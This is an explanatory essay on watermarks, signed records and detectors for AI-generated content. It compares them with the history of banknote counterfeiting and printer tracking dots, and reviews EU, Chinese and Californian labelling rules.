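### A watermark from another picture

Moving a signed record from one photograph to another is easy to detect, because the record contains a hash of the original file and the new file doesn't match it. A digital watermark isn't tied to an exact file, because it is designed to remain detectable after someone crops or compresses the picture.

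Young and colleagues conclude that moving a watermark from one picture to another is difficult but possible, especially with machine learning. Someone who learns how a watermarking system works may also be able to imitate its mark without copying an existing one. This is a judgement about what a capable adversary could do, not about how often such attempts succeed, which will vary between systems.

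A watermark that contains an identification number offers some protection, because the issuer can keep a register that links each number to a signed record of the marked picture. Suppose someone transplants the watermark from an AI picture of a cat onto a real photograph of a flood. The detector will find a genuine number, but the register will return the record of the cat. If the record includes a thumbnail, a person can see the mismatch at once. Software can also detect it, because neither the hash nor the fingerprint of the flood photograph will match the record.

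A watermark that only indicates "AI", such as SynthID-Text as published, can't be checked this way, because it doesn't point to any particular record.

### When a real photograph looks synthetic

An AI mark on genuine footage can do as much harm as a missing mark on a fake. If a detector reports an AI watermark in a bystander's video of a police beating, the officer can deny that the beating happened. The bystander then has to prove that the video is real, and may be accused of faking it.

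A genuine mark can discredit a real photograph. In one case that Young and colleagues work through, someone uses an AI tool to make a small, unimportant edit to a real photograph. The tool accurately records that it changed part of the picture, but a crude checker reduces that record to a label such as "AI-generated", and viewers dismiss the whole scene. Someone might arrange this on purpose, but it can also happen by accident, since some photo apps use AI for touch-ups without making this clear to the user.

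Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show where a picture was edited and, if possible, what it looked like before. A viewer who sees that the AI tool changed only a patch of sky can still take the beating in the picture seriously. This works only if the full record survives, which it seldom does on social media.

A real photograph can also lose credibility because of a mark on another picture. If a similar AI-made picture is circulating, a detector may correctly identify it as synthetic, and people may apply that result to the real photograph. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original photograph the only trustworthy protection against a claim that it is fake.

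A forger can also do the reverse and make an AI picture look like a photograph, for instance by using a certificate stolen from a camera. The defence then depends on someone reporting the theft and on checking tools having an up-to-date list of trusted signers.

### The combinations that Microsoft trusts most

Young and colleagues also examined how a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint work when an issuer uses them together. They assumed that a secure online service had made and signed the picture, and that the issuer kept registers linking all three. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get, allowing for attacks and errors.

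Only 20 of the 60 justify high confidence. In these, either the file has a valid signed record that matches it exactly, or the record is missing but a watermark leads to a stored copy that matches exactly. Confidence falls quickly without an exact match, as the results below show.

| Signed record in the file | What else the checker finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and matches the file | Nothing more needed | High |
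| Missing | A watermark leads to a stored record that matches the file | High |
| Missing | A watermark leads to a stored record that doesn't match the file | Low |
| Missing | No readable watermark, but a similar fingerprint | Lowest |

Here the watermark is for finding the record. A watermark alone never justifies high confidence, because the detector may be wrong and someone may have altered or transplanted the mark.

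Exact matching treats harmless changes like harmful ones. If a social media site shrinks a picture, the result drops to low confidence, just as it would if someone had replaced a face, even when the watermark still leads to the right record.

Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results, while investigators get access to the weaker ones. This would prevent many misleading labels, but the public tools would then show no result for most pictures today. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* says it is unclear whether Microsoft will adopt its own recommendations.

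The ranking is more convincing as logic than as a measure of performance, because the researchers reasoned through possible cases and did not count how often each occurs. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in a system built around signed records. The Nikon case shows the ranking's main limit. The picture of the pug had a valid record that matched the file exactly, and only a check for revocation could have exposed it. Young and colleagues exclude conventional offline cameras from their high-confidence results for this kind of reason.

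### How much should one mark count?

A detected mark is evidence, and its strength depends partly on whether anyone had a reason to put it there falsely. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 disputed pictures, half of them AI-made. Suppose also that 60 percent of the AI pictures have a readable mark and that someone has given 2 percent of the real ones a false AI mark. The editor will see the mark on 300 AI pictures and 10 real ones, so the chance that a marked picture is AI-made is

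- 300 / (300 + 10) ≈ 97 percent

Now suppose that all the pictures show misconduct by powerful people, who have managed to get false marks onto 30 percent of the real ones. The chance falls to

- 300 / (300 + 150) ≈ 67 percent

The detector works equally well in both cases. The second editor needs more evidence because the pictures are ones that somebody wants to discredit.

The most useful evidence would be an earlier record of the same picture. If the photographer's camera signed the original on Monday and the version with an AI mark first appeared on Wednesday, an editor can compare the two and see what changed. News organisations can start keeping such records for their own work. In May 2026, Canon announced a system for them that issues certificates to two of its camera models, adds trusted time-stamps and manages the resulting records (Canon, 2026). A newsroom with a complete register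 could also spot a signed picture that none of its photographers had sent in, the check the Bank of Portugal lacked.

An outsider who finds a disputed picture online may not know whose register to search. Young and colleagues suggest that photographers could one day deposit their records in a shared system. Anyone could then find a picture's original record and its date, even after someone else had signed the picture as synthetic. They leave open whether one organisation or many should run the system.

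## Who can read the marks when every issuer has its own?

Before 1863, the United States had so many issuers of paper money that nobody could know all their notes by sight, and shopkeepers bought printed guides to tell good notes from bad. Each AI company can likewise have its own watermark, and a detector made for one company's mark usually can't read another's.

### Thousands of notes to know

Before the Civil War, the federal government minted coins but left nearly all paper money to banks with charters from the states. Each bank chose its own pictures and denominations, which sometimes included $3 notes. Stephen Mihm's history *A Nation of Counterfeiters* (2007) reports more than ten thousand different kinds of note in the 1850s. The Secret Service's history gives a similar total for the early 1860s, with about 7,000 kinds of genuine note from some 1,600 banks and 4,000 kinds of counterfeit.

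A storekeeper in Ohio who was offered a note from a Vermont bank had probably never seen the design, so he could learn little even from a close look. He also had to judge whether the bank would pay, because a genuine note from a distant or failing bank was worth less than its face value.

Publishers sold guides called bank note reporters or counterfeit detectors. These listed the banks and the discount at which brokers would buy each bank's notes, and described known counterfeits. In 1842 John Thompson, a Wall Street broker, started one of the best-known guides. A storekeeper looked up the bank and the denomination, then compared the note with the printed description.

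The guides could only describe forgeries that someone had already discovered, so a new forgery could pass until the next edition. Forgers could also buy the guides, so if Thompson warned storekeepers about a misplaced letter, he also told the forger what to correct. Readers had to trust the publisher as well. Thompson traded in the notes he rated, and critics accused publishers of taking money from banks in return for more favorable reports.

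Some forgers took worthless notes from a failed bank and replaced its name with that of a sound bank. The paper and most of the engraving were genuine, so to spot the forgery, storekeepers needed to know that the sound bank had never used that design. *Hodges' American Bank Note Safe-Guard* described more than ten thousand genuine notes to help them check.

Herman Melville made fun of these guides in his novel *The Confidence-Man* (1857). An old man on a Mississippi steamboat consults his counterfeit detector about a $3 note and learns that a good one has a tiny goose hidden in the picture. He can't find the goose. His companion, who may be a swindler, tells him to throw the detector away.

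Mihm argues that many traders cared mainly about whether the next person would take a note. A good counterfeit of a sound bank's note could therefore pass more easily than a genuine note from a bank that people distrusted.

### One set of designs for every bank

Congress changed the system while looking for ways to pay for the Civil War. The federal government began issuing its own "greenback" notes in 1862, and an Act of February 1863 created national banks, whose notes shared the same designs and differed only in details such as the bank's name. In 1865 Congress approved a 10 percent tax on state banks' notes, which drove them out of use. A storekeeper now had a few designs to learn for each denomination instead of thousands.

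Guides also became more useful in the 1860s, when Laban Heath of Boston published one with impressions from the government's plates, so readers could compare a note with genuine engraving instead of with a description.

Uniform notes also gave forgers a larger market, because one good plate could imitate money that people accepted in every state. In July 1865 the Treasury set up the Secret Service to pursue counterfeiters across the country, which local police could not easily do. The often-repeated claim that a third to a half of the currency was counterfeit by then is a guess, since nobody had counted. Counterfeiting became much less common over the following decades, but we can't attribute the whole decline to uniform notes, because the new designs, the tax and the Secret Service were all introduced within a few years.

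### A separate detector for each company

Anthropic explains that its key can't be used to tell whether a different AI wrote a text, because another company would use a different key and perhaps a different method. An American storekeeper handed an unfamiliar note could at least read the bank's name on it and look up that bank, whereas a reader who suspects that an AI wrote an essay doesn't know which company's detector to try.

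Pictures present the same problem. According to IPTC's guide to the EU's rules, fact-checkers have to upload an image by hand to each AI company's system in turn. Besides taking time, this makes false alarms more likely. Suppose 20 companies each offered a text detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human writing, and that their mistakes were unrelated. Someone who tried all 20 on a human-written text would get at least one false alarm with a probability of

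- 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

Some companies have begun to share a watermark. OpenAI adds Google's SynthID to its images, and according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, Google's detector also recognises content from NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Google first offered the detector to journalists and other media professionals, then opened it to everyone, a change Rijo (2026) reported on 7 October in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. The detector accepts images, video and audio, but not text.

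OpenAI has a free public page that checks images, audio and PDFs for OpenAI's marks. Its text detector is open only to approved research, academic and similar institutions that study how well such marks work or how people understand the results. OpenAI says other applications are outside the programme for now. Turning on the watermark for its own text doesn't give a business access to the detector.

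Anthropic lets more kinds of organisation apply for its text detector, including police forces and the media, and says it plans to widen access.

| Company | What anyone can check | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed records on Claude's files | Eligible public-interest organisations and some businesses |
| Google | SynthID in images, video and audio from Google and its partners | Not covered by the public detector |
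| OpenAI | Marks in its images, audio and PDFs | Approved research, academic and similar institutions |

### Why not open every detector?

A paper watermark is safe to show to everyone because seeing the design doesn't give anyone the mould that makes it. Claude's text watermark uses the same key to make the mark and to detect it. If Anthropic published the key, anyone could test a text themselves, but anyone could also make another model write text that passes as Claude's, or find out which words to change to remove the mark.

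Even if a company keeps the key to itself and only tests what people send in, an adversary can learn from the results. A numerical score especially helps the adversary, because it shows whether each change to an item weakened the mark. A plain yes or no reveals less, but honest users then learn less about how strong the evidence is.

In its response to the second draft of the EU's code of practice, Google warned that public detectors let malicious actors probe the marks, especially if the results include confidence levels. It asked the drafters to drop the requirement for public detectors, or at least to limit the results to "Detected" or "Not Detected". Google also wanted fewer obligations in general, but the security concern is sound, and Young and colleagues at Microsoft raised it too.

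Google has since opened its detector anyway, with limits. Rijo reports that the detector's terms bar bulk queries. Anyone who uses the Gemini app for the same check must sign in and can submit only one file at a time, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. These rules slow an automated attack but do little against someone who needs only a few attempts. According to a guide by the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, people have already made tools that they claim can remove SynthID.

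Secrecy probably does more to prevent people from forging a watermark than from removing one. Thorough rewording usually removes a text watermark even without the key, and a detector could only show the writer when they had reworded enough. But someone who wants to put Claude's mark into a rival's writing needs to know which words the key favours.

### Signatures made of words

Digital signatures avoid this problem for files, because the public key can check a signature but can't make one. In 2023 cryptographers proposed doing the same for text by hiding a signature in the words themselves. It works roughly like this:

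1. The model writes an opening passage as usual.
2. Software hashes the passage and signs the hash with a secret key. The signature is a string of 0s and 1s.
3. The model writes the next few words, and software computes a 0 or a 1 from them. If this matches the next digit of the signature, the words stay. If not, the model tries again.
4. The model continues until the text contains the whole signature.

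Anyone can recover the signature's digits from the later words and use the public key to check the signature against the opening passage. The cryptographers proved that an adversary can't forge a signature for a new passage, and that nobody can tell the marked text from ordinary output without the public key. The method takes more computing because each digit needs two attempts on average.

It also needs a long text. A compact signature has about 384 digits. If each one took four tokens, the signature alone would need

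- 384 × 4 = 1,536 tokens

or about 1,150 English words. The EU's code expects companies to mark text of little more than 200 tokens, about 150 words. Predictable text needs even more room because the model has few alternatives to try. The cryptographers handled this with error correction, which adds spare digits so that the checker can recover the signature even if some are wrong.

Editing is a more serious problem. Changing one word of the opening passage makes the signature invalid. The method prevents forging, but it makes the mark easier to strip because an adversary can test every change on their own computer, where no company can limit the number of attempts.

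Another design from 2023 trains one neural network to add the mark and another to detect it, and publishes only the detector. The mark can survive more editing, but the design relies on adversaries being unable to work out the marking network from the detector, which nobody has proved. Anthropic and OpenAI use neither design and rely on secret keys for their text watermarks.

### What Article 50 requires

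Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Companies may consider cost, the type of content and the state of the technology. The law exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied.

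Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. The same applies to AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For obviously artistic or satirical work, the notice can be less intrusive, for example in a film's end credits.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, but the duty to disclose deepfakes applied at once, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

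Article 50 doesn't define a good mark. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026, sets out specific commitments to fill this gap. The European Commission and a board of representatives from the member states have since confirmed that signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and demonstrate the adequacy of its own methods to each national authority that asks.

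By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, and 103 of them had signed the part on marking and detection, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Luma and Kling AI are not on the list. Their files lacked signed records when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested them in September.

### What signatories promise

No single technique yet meets all four of the law's standards, so signatories must mark images, audio, video and text files such as PDFs with both a signed record and a digital watermark. Text copied from a chat window has no metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs no mark. Fingerprints are optional and aren't sufficient on their own. A company can use a single technique if it can prove to the authorities that it works at least as well as the record and watermark together.

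Signatories must also provide a free detector for every kind of mark they use, and must make it available to the general public if the public may see the content. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make unusually heavy use of a costly detector, but they may never charge regulators, police, journalists, researchers or civil society groups.

Text is the main exception. Signatories may restrict a text watermark's detector to verified experts until better methods become standard, because its results are less reliable. OpenAI's detector, for example, finds between 42 and 69 percent of marked texts, depending on the language, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Under the Code, experts with a legitimate need, including the media and fact-checkers, should still have access. OpenAI's current terms seem to limit access to people studying how watermarks work,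 which would exclude a newspaper that only wants to check a suspicious document.

The Code also covers companies that close. A signatory that shuts down its detector without replacing it must give it to the authorities so that they can still check old content, whereas American storekeepers had no such help with the notes of failed banks.

Signatories must not sell, promote or advertise tools made to get around the marks. They must also forbid their users from removing or tampering with the signed records, although companies that release open-source models need only advise against it. The ban on selling these tools binds only signatories, and the toolmakers have little reason to sign.

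The Code's performance standards are looser. It lists the treatment a mark should withstand, including cropping, screenshots, translation and printing followed by scanning. Under the Code, companies should also consider deliberate attacks. But it sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate. Companies use their own tests until there are recognised ones, and the authorities can review the results. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code with detectors of very different quality.

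The drafters and Google disagreed about whether the law requires detectors. Google argued that content can be "detectable" even if the company doesn't provide a detection tool. That is a possible reading, but if the company keeps a mark's key secret, no one else can detect the mark unless the company provides a tool or does the check itself.

Article 50 also requires that people receive information clearly, at the latest when they first encounter the content. Google pointed out that a detector can't do this, since people have to see a picture before they can upload it. Ball (2026) similarly objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Free detectors help people who already have doubts, but informing everyone else requires a visible label.

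### Finding the right detector

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. The Code lets them choose among these methods or find another that works as well:

- A standard way for software to send a file to the relevant companies' detectors and interpret their answers.
- A public "signpost" in the content that tells software which detector to use.
- A shared detector that several companies run together and others can join.

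Software that sends a picture to several companies' detectors would spare fact-checkers from uploading it to each company's site. But if the software tried every detector, the false alarms would still add up, and more companies would receive the picture. A signpost avoids both problems by naming one detector, much as an American banknote named the bank that issued it.

A signpost doesn't have to be as secure as the watermark, because it only tells the checker which detector to use, while the watermark is the evidence. A forged signpost would send the checker to a detector that found nothing. Removing a real one would do more harm, because the checker would no longer know which detector to try, even though the watermark might still be there.

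Google objected to an earlier draft that would have required a similar public mark, saying that nobody had proved the technology at large scale or for every type of content. The final Code includes such a mark as only one of the options. When Google signed in July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) presented the growing use of SynthID as a step towards watermarking tools that work across companies.

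If most companies adopted Google's SynthID, people would have less to check, just as they did with uniform banknotes. But they would also depend on one company's technology, and a way to strip or imitate its watermark would affect everyone who used it. When discussing watermarks from outside suppliers, Google warned that a defect in a widely used method could have an outsized impact.

None of this necessarily gives the public access to text detectors. By February, someone could be able to check pictures from many companies in one place but still need permission to check an essay.

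### Marks on silver

DLA Piper compares the Code to hallmarks, the small symbols stamped on the back of English silver. The marks show that the metal is sterling, where and when an office tested it, and who made the piece. The English system has existed in some form for nearly seven centuries.

Silver has many makers, as AI content does, but silversmiths all use the same set of symbols. A dealer who has learned them can read the marks on any maker's spoon without asking anyone's permission. The Code's interoperability rules aim for something similar. The United States went further in the 1860s by giving every national bank the same notes.

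An AI company marks its own output and usually tests its own detector, so its mark is more like a silversmith's initials than an assay office's mark. DLA Piper compares the AI company to the assay office, which tests the silver and strikes the mark, but an assay office is independent of the silversmith.

Owners also want to keep a hallmark, because buyers pay more for sterling silver. DLA Piper likens an AI label to a mark showing that a spoon is only electroplated. A dishonest dealer would want that mark gone.

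## Can machines be made to enforce the marks?

A cashier or a silver dealer checks a mark after someone has made the item. In the early 1990s, central banks began looking for ways to stop machines from making forgeries in the first place. According to Currency News, the effort began with a study group on colour copiers and scanners set up by the central banks of the G10, a group of large economies. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on government documents, reports that the manufacturers were worried too, because governments might restrict a product that produced counterfeit banknotes. So the two sides cooperated, mostly by private agreement.

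### Five small circles

Many colour copiers stop when someone tries to copy a banknote. Kuhn's *The EURion Constellation* (2002), a single slide by a Cambridge computer scientist, explains how they recognise one. The copier searches for five circles in a fixed arrangement, each about a millimetre across and usually yellow, green or orange. Kuhn named the pattern after the constellation Orion and EUR, the code for the euro. The pattern is easy to overlook. On one British £20 note the circles were the heads of musical notes, and on the American $20 they are the zeros in small yellow 20s.

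Banknotes have had the pattern since about 1996, and dozens of countries now use it or a variant. A 1994 patent application suggests that Omron, a Japanese electronics company, designed it. The central banks and copier makers kept the details secret, including the terms on which the makers adopted it. There is no public count of the copies it has stopped.

Richard Clayton (2004), another security researcher, wrote on a cryptography mailing list that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet were enough to set off one copier. Anyone can print the circles on anything, so they are useless as evidence that a note is genuine. In December 2025 they appeared on settlement cheques for customers of an American health insurer.

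The circles work against forgers because anyone copying a note has to put a genuine one on the copier's glass, and the central bank has already printed the circles on it. A forger who redraws the design can leave them out, but redrawing takes the skill that the copier was supposed to replace.

### Why Photoshop won't open a banknote

By the late 1990s a forger could scan a note at home, edit it on a computer and print it without using a copier. In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised work on a system to prevent this, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed it. The group had 27 members in 2004 and now lists 36 in *About CBCDG*.

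Its Counterfeit Deterrence System looks for a digital watermark instead of the circles. The issuers hide the watermark in the note's printed artwork. The American company Digimarc supplies it under a contract that runs to the end of 2029. Software with the system won't process an image if it recognises a protected note there. The central banks gave the code to manufacturers free, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004), but confidentiality agreements kept the Federal Reserve from revealing how many used it. Murdoch's *Software detection of banknote images* (2006) found the system in Adobe Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, and some home printers and scanners.

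The public found out because a customer complained on a support forum that Photoshop behaved strangely when he opened a picture of a $20 note. Adobe then admitted that it had added the code and kept quiet at the bankers' request, as CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures* reported in 2004. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, has published an email from around that time, apparently from someone at Adobe. The writer says the outcry has taken a little longer than expected and asks for approval of the company's draft public reply.

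Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, thought Adobe should have prominently disclosed the technology to its customers. He also wondered how closely the company had been able to study code it hadn't written. Some customers feared that software would next block copyrighted or adult pictures. Bruce Schneier, another security expert, praised the technology. The central banks' group answers the privacy complaint in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, where it says that the system doesn't track anyone's computer use and that independent testing has confirmed this.

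The block also stopped people who had permission. Jason Sheldon, a graphic designer, had written authorisation from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes, but he told The Register (*Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users*, 2004) that he couldn't do it in Photoshop. To remedy this, the central banks supplied approved images themselves, so a designer with a lawful purpose had to get them from the issuer.

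People began finding ways around the block almost as soon as they heard of it. A reader of *Photoshop and Currency*, a post on Princeton University's CITP Blog, compared the block to "security" screws, which need a special driver. At first only people with a drill press could make the driver, but shops soon sold sets cheaply.

Adobe still describes the system as something it included at the central banks' request, not as a legal duty. The European Central Bank had wanted more, and in 2004 it was considering whether to recommend a law requiring currency detection in any product that could capture or transfer images for counterfeiting. The Princeton post objected that the wording would cover nearly every general-purpose communication technology, including the internet.

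### Yellow dots on every page

Manufacturers also agreed to mark what their machines printed. Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page, whatever its content, so that police can trace the machine. Xerox and Canon developed the idea in the 1980s. The Japanese manufacturers' association later offered the central banks a "voluntary arrangement" in which each company would add the dots and hand over a list of its codes every year. *Tracking dots in printers* dates the start to about 1993 and suggests that the companies volunteered to avoid being forced to take part.

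Police who found a forged note scanned it with a program called BITMAP, which identified the printer's manufacturer. They then asked the manufacturer which machine had printed the note. The companies helped without charge, though by 1997 the central banks were collecting information about those that were slow to help. By 1998 about 23 countries had the program.

The public first heard of the dots in 2004, when Dutch authorities used them to track counterfeiters. The next year the EFF compared test pages its supporters had sent in and worked out the code for one line of Xerox printers. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that the dots recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The US Secret Service admitted that it had made a deal with manufacturers and said it used the information only to investigate counterfeiting. The EFF pointed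 out that no law limited it to that use, and feared for people who print leaflets against their governments.

European police did use the dots for other purposes. In 2003 the Council of the European Union agreed to fund a central database at Europol, the EU's police agency, based on a description so vague that its members may not have understood it. By 2007 Europol was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros. The history found no evidence that elected officials ever weighed the system's benefits against its dangers.

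Ordinary people have benefited from the dots too. In 2025, collectors examined some supposed prototype Pokémon cards from the 1990s and found dots showing that they were printed in 2024. But people who leak documents to expose wrongdoing have good reason to hide the dots, and in 2018 researchers in Dresden released software to help them do so.

The dots resemble an AI company's watermark more than the five circles do, because in both cases the machine marks its own output without asking the user, and the issuer intends only a few trusted people to read the mark. Anthropic says its text watermark contains nothing about the user, which would be an important difference. Europol's requests show why users might want evidence beyond the company's statement, since a mark that identified them could outlast the company's purpose in adding it.

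### How much did the machines help?

Counterfeits are now rare, but the figures don't show how much of that is due to these systems. American forgers turned to digital equipment in the decade to 2005, just as the systems were being added to copiers and then computers. Murdoch also observed that small-scale counterfeiting had increased. This doesn't prove that the systems failed, because many notes and scanners of the time predated them, and the increase might have been larger without them.

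Canada's figures are just as hard to interpret. Its new $10 note had the circles from 2001 and its new $5 note from 2002, but counterfeiting fell sharply only after 2004, when detection software was spreading and the Bank of Canada was also issuing better-protected notes.

In a November 2025 opinion, the European Central Bank (2025) still lists deterrence systems among its defences. It also cites a finding that detected counterfeits remain "under control", although high-quality fakes and imitation security features are increasingly available online. A block in a home scanner can discourage someone who is curious or short of money, but it does nothing to stop a professional workshop from selling finished notes.

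### Dennett's argument

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed using the same approach against AI in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay in The Atlantic in May 2023. By "counterfeit people" he meant AI systems that pass for human. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces the main passages. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Societies depend on trust. Counterfeiting money undermines trust, so states have always treated it as a very serious crime.
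2. AI now lets anyone make counterfeit people. We find it almost impossible not to treat something that talks sensibly as a person, and even experts get caught.
3. Counterfeit people are more dangerous than counterfeit money. They can manipulate voters until consent to government no longer means much, and they can reproduce.
4. We have kept counterfeit money to a nuisance, and the EURion system has helped. It isn't foolproof, but for almost everyone it costs more to defeat than it is worth.
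5. Computer scientists could put an almost indelible mark on AI output. Makers of phones, computers and televisions could install software that detects the mark and interrupts with a warning.
6. The law should therefore require such marks, punish anyone who disables them or passes on technology without them, and hold AI companies liable for misuse of their products.

Dennett wanted the liability to be strict, meaning a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence or bad intent. It would extend to "the products of their products", so a company could also be liable for what someone else built with its model.

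He presented the watermark as a way to meet a demand the historian Yuval Noah Harari had made in The Economist a few weeks earlier. Harari wanted the law to make AI disclose that it is AI, arguing that democracy is a conversation and people can't hold one if they don't know who is human. Harari's demand is simpler than Dennett's. A company could meet it by having its chatbot tell people it is AI, without a hidden mark or a detector in anyone's phone.

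### Is a fake person like a fake banknote?

Schliesser, a philosopher who had commented on Dennett's draft, doubts the comparison with money in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023). Schliesser argues that counterfeiting mainly hurt the sovereign, who needed control of the currency to collect taxes and pay salaries. Fake money could even help trade when coins were scarce. When power passed to parliaments in the nineteenth century, they abolished the death penalty for forgery.

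This underrates the harm to individuals. A London grocer who took a forged £1 note lost goods and change, and the Portuguese fraud of 1925 damaged confidence in a government. But Schliesser is right that harsh penalties are poor evidence of how much harm a crime does. They are also poor evidence of what prevents it, since forged notes multiplied in Britain while the courts were hanging forgers.

Some philosophers on Daily Nous accused Dennett of inconsistency. He had argued for decades that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that treating it as having them helps us predict what it does. They asked why a chatbot that passes this test would be counterfeit. Another commenter answered that Dennett had never treated "person" and "system with beliefs" as the same thing. That reply seems correct, but a policy against impersonation doesn't need to settle the question, because a chatbot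 that people know is a chatbot deceives nobody about what it is, whether or not it has beliefs.

A harder problem for Dennett is that fake people mostly send short messages. The EU's Code expects a text watermark only in passages of roughly 150 words or more, and a romance fraudster's bot can do a lot of damage with ten-word messages. A phone could check a cloned voice or a video call for a watermark, but it couldn't check a text such as "I miss you, can you lend me £200?"

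### What a copier can recognise

Dennett is right that we have kept counterfeit money to a nuisance, at least where fakes are as rare as in the euro area. EURion plausibly helped, but nobody has measured by how much, and watermarks, holograms, police and sorting machines were also in use at the time. His argument works only if EURion's contribution was more than small, because he proposes to rely on a similar system where most of those other defences don't exist.

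The EURion mark is also easier to enforce than a mark on AI-generated content. A central bank designs its notes and prints the mark on every one, so a copier only has to recognise a known design. Someone who generates a fake video doesn't start from anything a central authority has marked, so the tool that makes the video has to add the mark, and the tool's owner may not want it there.

The nearest equivalent to EURion for pictures would be a mark on a real photograph that stopped AI tools from altering it. Photographers could add it to their own work, as central banks do to their notes. The mark would not stop anyone from generating a scene from a written description.

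### Models that anyone can run

When the manufacturers agreed to add tracking dots, almost the whole industry was Japanese and one association could negotiate for it. A printer is also a physical product that few people could build themselves. An AI model, by contrast, is a set of files, mainly containing its weights, which are the numbers produced by training. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with a suitable computer can copy and run the model, and the company can't get the copies back.

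In 2023 Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who specialises in detecting fake images, pointed out that anyone could delete the watermarking function from the image generator Stable Diffusion, because its code was public.

Dennett's test for a good mark is whether it costs more to defeat than it is worth. With openly released models, only one person has to pay that cost:

- cost per user = cost of removing the mark once / number of people who share the result

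If an expert spends 100 hours removing the mark from an AI model and 10,000 people download the altered version, the work comes to 36 seconds per download. Workarounds for Photoshop's block on banknote images spread the same way. But a forger who got past Photoshop still had to print, store and spend every note, and could get caught at each step. Someone with an altered model can produce and post thousands of pictures without leaving home.

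Farid proposed training image generators on watermarked pictures so that they would learn to reproduce the watermark. The watermark would then not depend on a separate function that someone could delete. This would make it harder to remove, though further training on unmarked pictures may weaken it. The proposal would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

Strict liability could extend to the companies that publish models. If a company had to pay for every misuse of every altered copy, it would probably stop publishing weights. Dennett might have welcomed that. But researchers and small businesses that use open models honestly would lose them, and publishers outside the law's reach could keep releasing weights.

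### Control at the gates

Farid accepted that unscrupulous people would ignore any rule about marking, but he thought the harm would still fall significantly if a few large gatekeepers banned software that didn't comply. He named Apple's and Google's app stores, the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and GitHub, where many programmers publish their code.

Enforcement through app stores is the best answer to the objection about copied weights. Most people use what is easy to find, so a face-swapping app removed from app stores will lose most of its casual users even if experts can still get it. This approach resembles the British laws on paper moulds, which controlled the equipment because finished forgeries were so hard to trace. App stores could also have required Luma, the AI service whose files had no machine-readable mark, to add one before they listed its app.

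Platforms that distribute videos can also check them for marks. A fake video does little harm until it has an audience, so its maker usually needs a large platform, even if the model runs on a home computer. If the video is unmarked, the platform has to rely on other evidence, such as visible errors or the account's history, and will make more mistakes.

Hosting sites and cloud companies can enforce the marks only in part. A site in another country can host a model that GitHub has removed. A cloud company can easily refuse to offer an unmarked model in its catalogue, but to learn what a customer is running privately, it would have to inspect the customer's work. Schliesser warned of this kind of danger, fearing that alarm about counterfeit people could lead governments to build a surveillance society that would be hard to undo.

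That could easily begin with Farid's own design. He noted that an image watermark has room for "a unique user ID" as well as the name of the software. Investigators could then trace a fake video of a candidate, or a satirical picture of a president, to the account that made it. Manufacturers built the tracking dots into their machines about a decade before the public found out.

### Duties on platforms and devices in China and California

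Two laws now place some of these duties on intermediaries. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in effect since 1 September 2025, require AI services to put a hidden label in a file's metadata and to add a visible label where the content might confuse or mislead people.

Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label. If they find it, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user declares that AI was involved, they must say that the content may be AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated. With these three levels, platforms avoid treating a missing label as proof that a picture is real.

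Farid's idea about app stores appears in the Chinese rules too. A store must ask developers whether their app generates content with AI and, if so, check their labelling materials before listing the app. The rules also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter or forge labels, or to provide tools for doing so. The EU's Code bans such tools only for the companies that sign it.

The Chinese rules allow a service to leave out the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling. A film-maker can therefore use an AI-made shot without a caption across it. The service must keep a record for at least six months, which gives the authorities a way to find out who asked. Four government bodies issued the rules, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, and each enforces them within its own field.

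California's AI Transparency Act applies to AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems make, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detector. The Act doesn't cover text. California passed it in 2024, and an amendment of October 2025 moved its start from January to 2 August 2026. The amendment also added duties for other companies:

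| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines | Detect standard provenance data, let users inspect it, and not knowingly strip it |
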